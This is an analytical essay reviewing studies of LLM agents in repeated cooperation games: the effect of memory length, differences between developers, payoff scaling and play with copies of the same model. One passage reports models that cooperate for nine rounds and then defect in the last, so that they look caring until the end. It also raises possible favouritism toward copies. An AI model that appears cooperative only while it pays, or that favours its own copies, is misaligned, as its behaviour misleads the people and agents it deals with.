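Memory should help cooperation, since an agent can't reward or punish its partner's past actions if it can't remember them. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting copies of seven models play repeated games of up to 500 rounds. They told the agents to aim for long-term rewards and that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, which gave the agents ample reason to keep cooperating. They varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80.

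With no history, most models defected most of the time in most of the games. One or two rounds of history usually raised cooperation sharply. Beyond that, more history often reduced it. Cooperation stayed at 95% or above in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and declined in the other 18. Here are the cooperation rates of four models with 2 rounds and 80 rounds of history. (In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money, and each is tempted to claim slightly less than the other.)

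| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 92.1% → 20.6% | 43.5% → 5.2% | 42.0% → 2.7% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 100% → 100% | 75.4% → 4.0% | 92.8% → 12.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B** | 100% → 100% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 88.9% → 8.0% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100% → 100% | 99.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models tend to resist the effect, but size does not reliably predict which models will. GPT-OSS-120B has about six times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B, yet its cooperation held up only in the prisoner's dilemma and collapsed in the other two games. Llama-3.3-70B also did worse in a fourth game, about trust, cooperating only half the time even with a short history.

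The content of the history seems to affect cooperation more than its length does, although long prompts can confuse language models. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. An agent that sees 80 real rounds keeps finding reasons to retaliate, whereas one that sees only two soon loses sight of an old defection, which works much like forgiveness.

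Making the models explain their decisions often made this worse, perhaps because they listed old defections as they reasoned. In the game where explanation hurt Llama-3.3-70B most, it cooperated 6.9% of the time with 80 rounds of history. Without an explanation it cooperated every time. (Liu and colleagues also cite *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) as finding that reasoning models can cooperate less than others.)

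Cooperation also depends on what agents reason about. In the settings where cooperation survived, agents wrote more about the future. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one of the weaker models, Mistral-7B, on forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, which the training had not covered.

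This result is impressive, but 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. We can't tell which it learned when its copies always cooperate with each other. If a partner kept defecting, an agent that cooperates to protect a valuable relationship would stop helping, while an unconditional cooperator would continue.

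Liu and colleagues also paired agents with unequal memories. The agent that could see 80 past rounds tended to cooperate less than its partner, which could see only two. For Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the gap was 28 percentage points. Upgrading only one agent can therefore leave the other cooperating more than its partner does, even if both run on the same model.

### Differences between developers

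How much a model cooperates may depend as much on who trained it as on how capable it is. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models coordinated and reasoned strategically about equally well, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Cooperation fell across successive versions of OpenAI's Mini line, from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). It rose across successive versions of Google's Flash line, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3). Both lines became more capable over this period, so greater capability alone cannot explain either trend.

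Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation. The study supports this with averages and ranges for each developer, but doesn't compare these explanations directly. A rough calculation from its published rates makes the claim look doubtful, at least for size. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between them, but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Separating the nine models that Affonso calls frontier models from the other sixteen, which are mostly cheaper, accounts for 36%, while a random split into two groups would average only about 4%.

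The frontier models cooperated 55% of the time on average, compared with 30% for the other models. This difference might be due to capability, or to the two groups facing different opponents. The frontier models played only against scripted strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, and played each pairing once. The other models also played against each other. So the study can't show whether developer or capability matters more.

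Affonso's final-round results are better evidence of the models' objectives. According to the prompt, most games would last ten rounds, so an agent that gave no weight to its partner's payoff would gain by defecting in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

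Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not reason backwards from the end. It also cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves and only 4.5% of their defections, so it may simply have followed the same rule to the end. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is easier to read, because it looks like that of a patient agent that gives its partner little or no weight. Anyone who had watched only the first nine rounds could have mistaken it for an agent that cared. (All three models now have successors.)

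### Changing the units

A cooperation rate can also depend on details that should make no difference, such as the scale of b and c. Multiplying both by 1,000 doesn't change c/b, the patience an indifferent agent needs.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether models respect this. Copies of five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each choice led to a penalty of 0, 2, 6 or 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. The models' cooperation rates varied as follows:

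| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

Grok cooperated less than every other model at one payoff scale and more than every other model at another. A ranking of models based on a single set of payoffs could therefore reverse if the experimenter wrote the same game in different units. When the scale changed, some models cooperated more and others less, so no simple correction would make their cooperation rates comparable.

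Instructions about character also had unreliable effects. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern, but Qwen and Grok did not. Some models might have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, since the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, but that would not explain why the effect changes with the size of the penalties. Han and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

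These differences are large enough to affect claims about capability. If a new version of a model cooperates 20 percentage points more than the old one in a single game, the increase might disappear with a different payoff scale or prompt language. Such choices may account for part of the disagreement between studies.

### Copies and outsiders

Yadav and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Han and colleagues tested each model only with copies of itself, which is a weak test of how agents treat other groups. An agent that cooperates only with its in-group would cooperate with its copies as well as a universal cooperator would, provided it recognised them as insiders. The two strategies also looked the same on Hammond and Axelrod's grid until different clusters met.

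Copies also tend to make the same choices. If a model starts by cooperating and then matches what its partner does, two copies can cooperate indefinitely. With a different partner, the same model might defect in nearly every round. Low scores among copies can be misleading for the same reason. o3 tends to wait for others to share first, which would do less damage in a team where another agent went first.

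Affonso had sixteen of the models play each other. Most cooperated less with other models than with their own copies, so results from copies probably overstate how well groups of different models would do. This doesn't establish favouritism, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate less with a less cooperative partner, such as GPT-5 Nano, whether or not it recognises that partner as a different model. A test for favouritism could give a model two partners with identical records of play, one a copy and the other a different model. Repeating the test with each new version, at several payoff scales, would show whether the model's treatment of other models changes as it becomes more capable.
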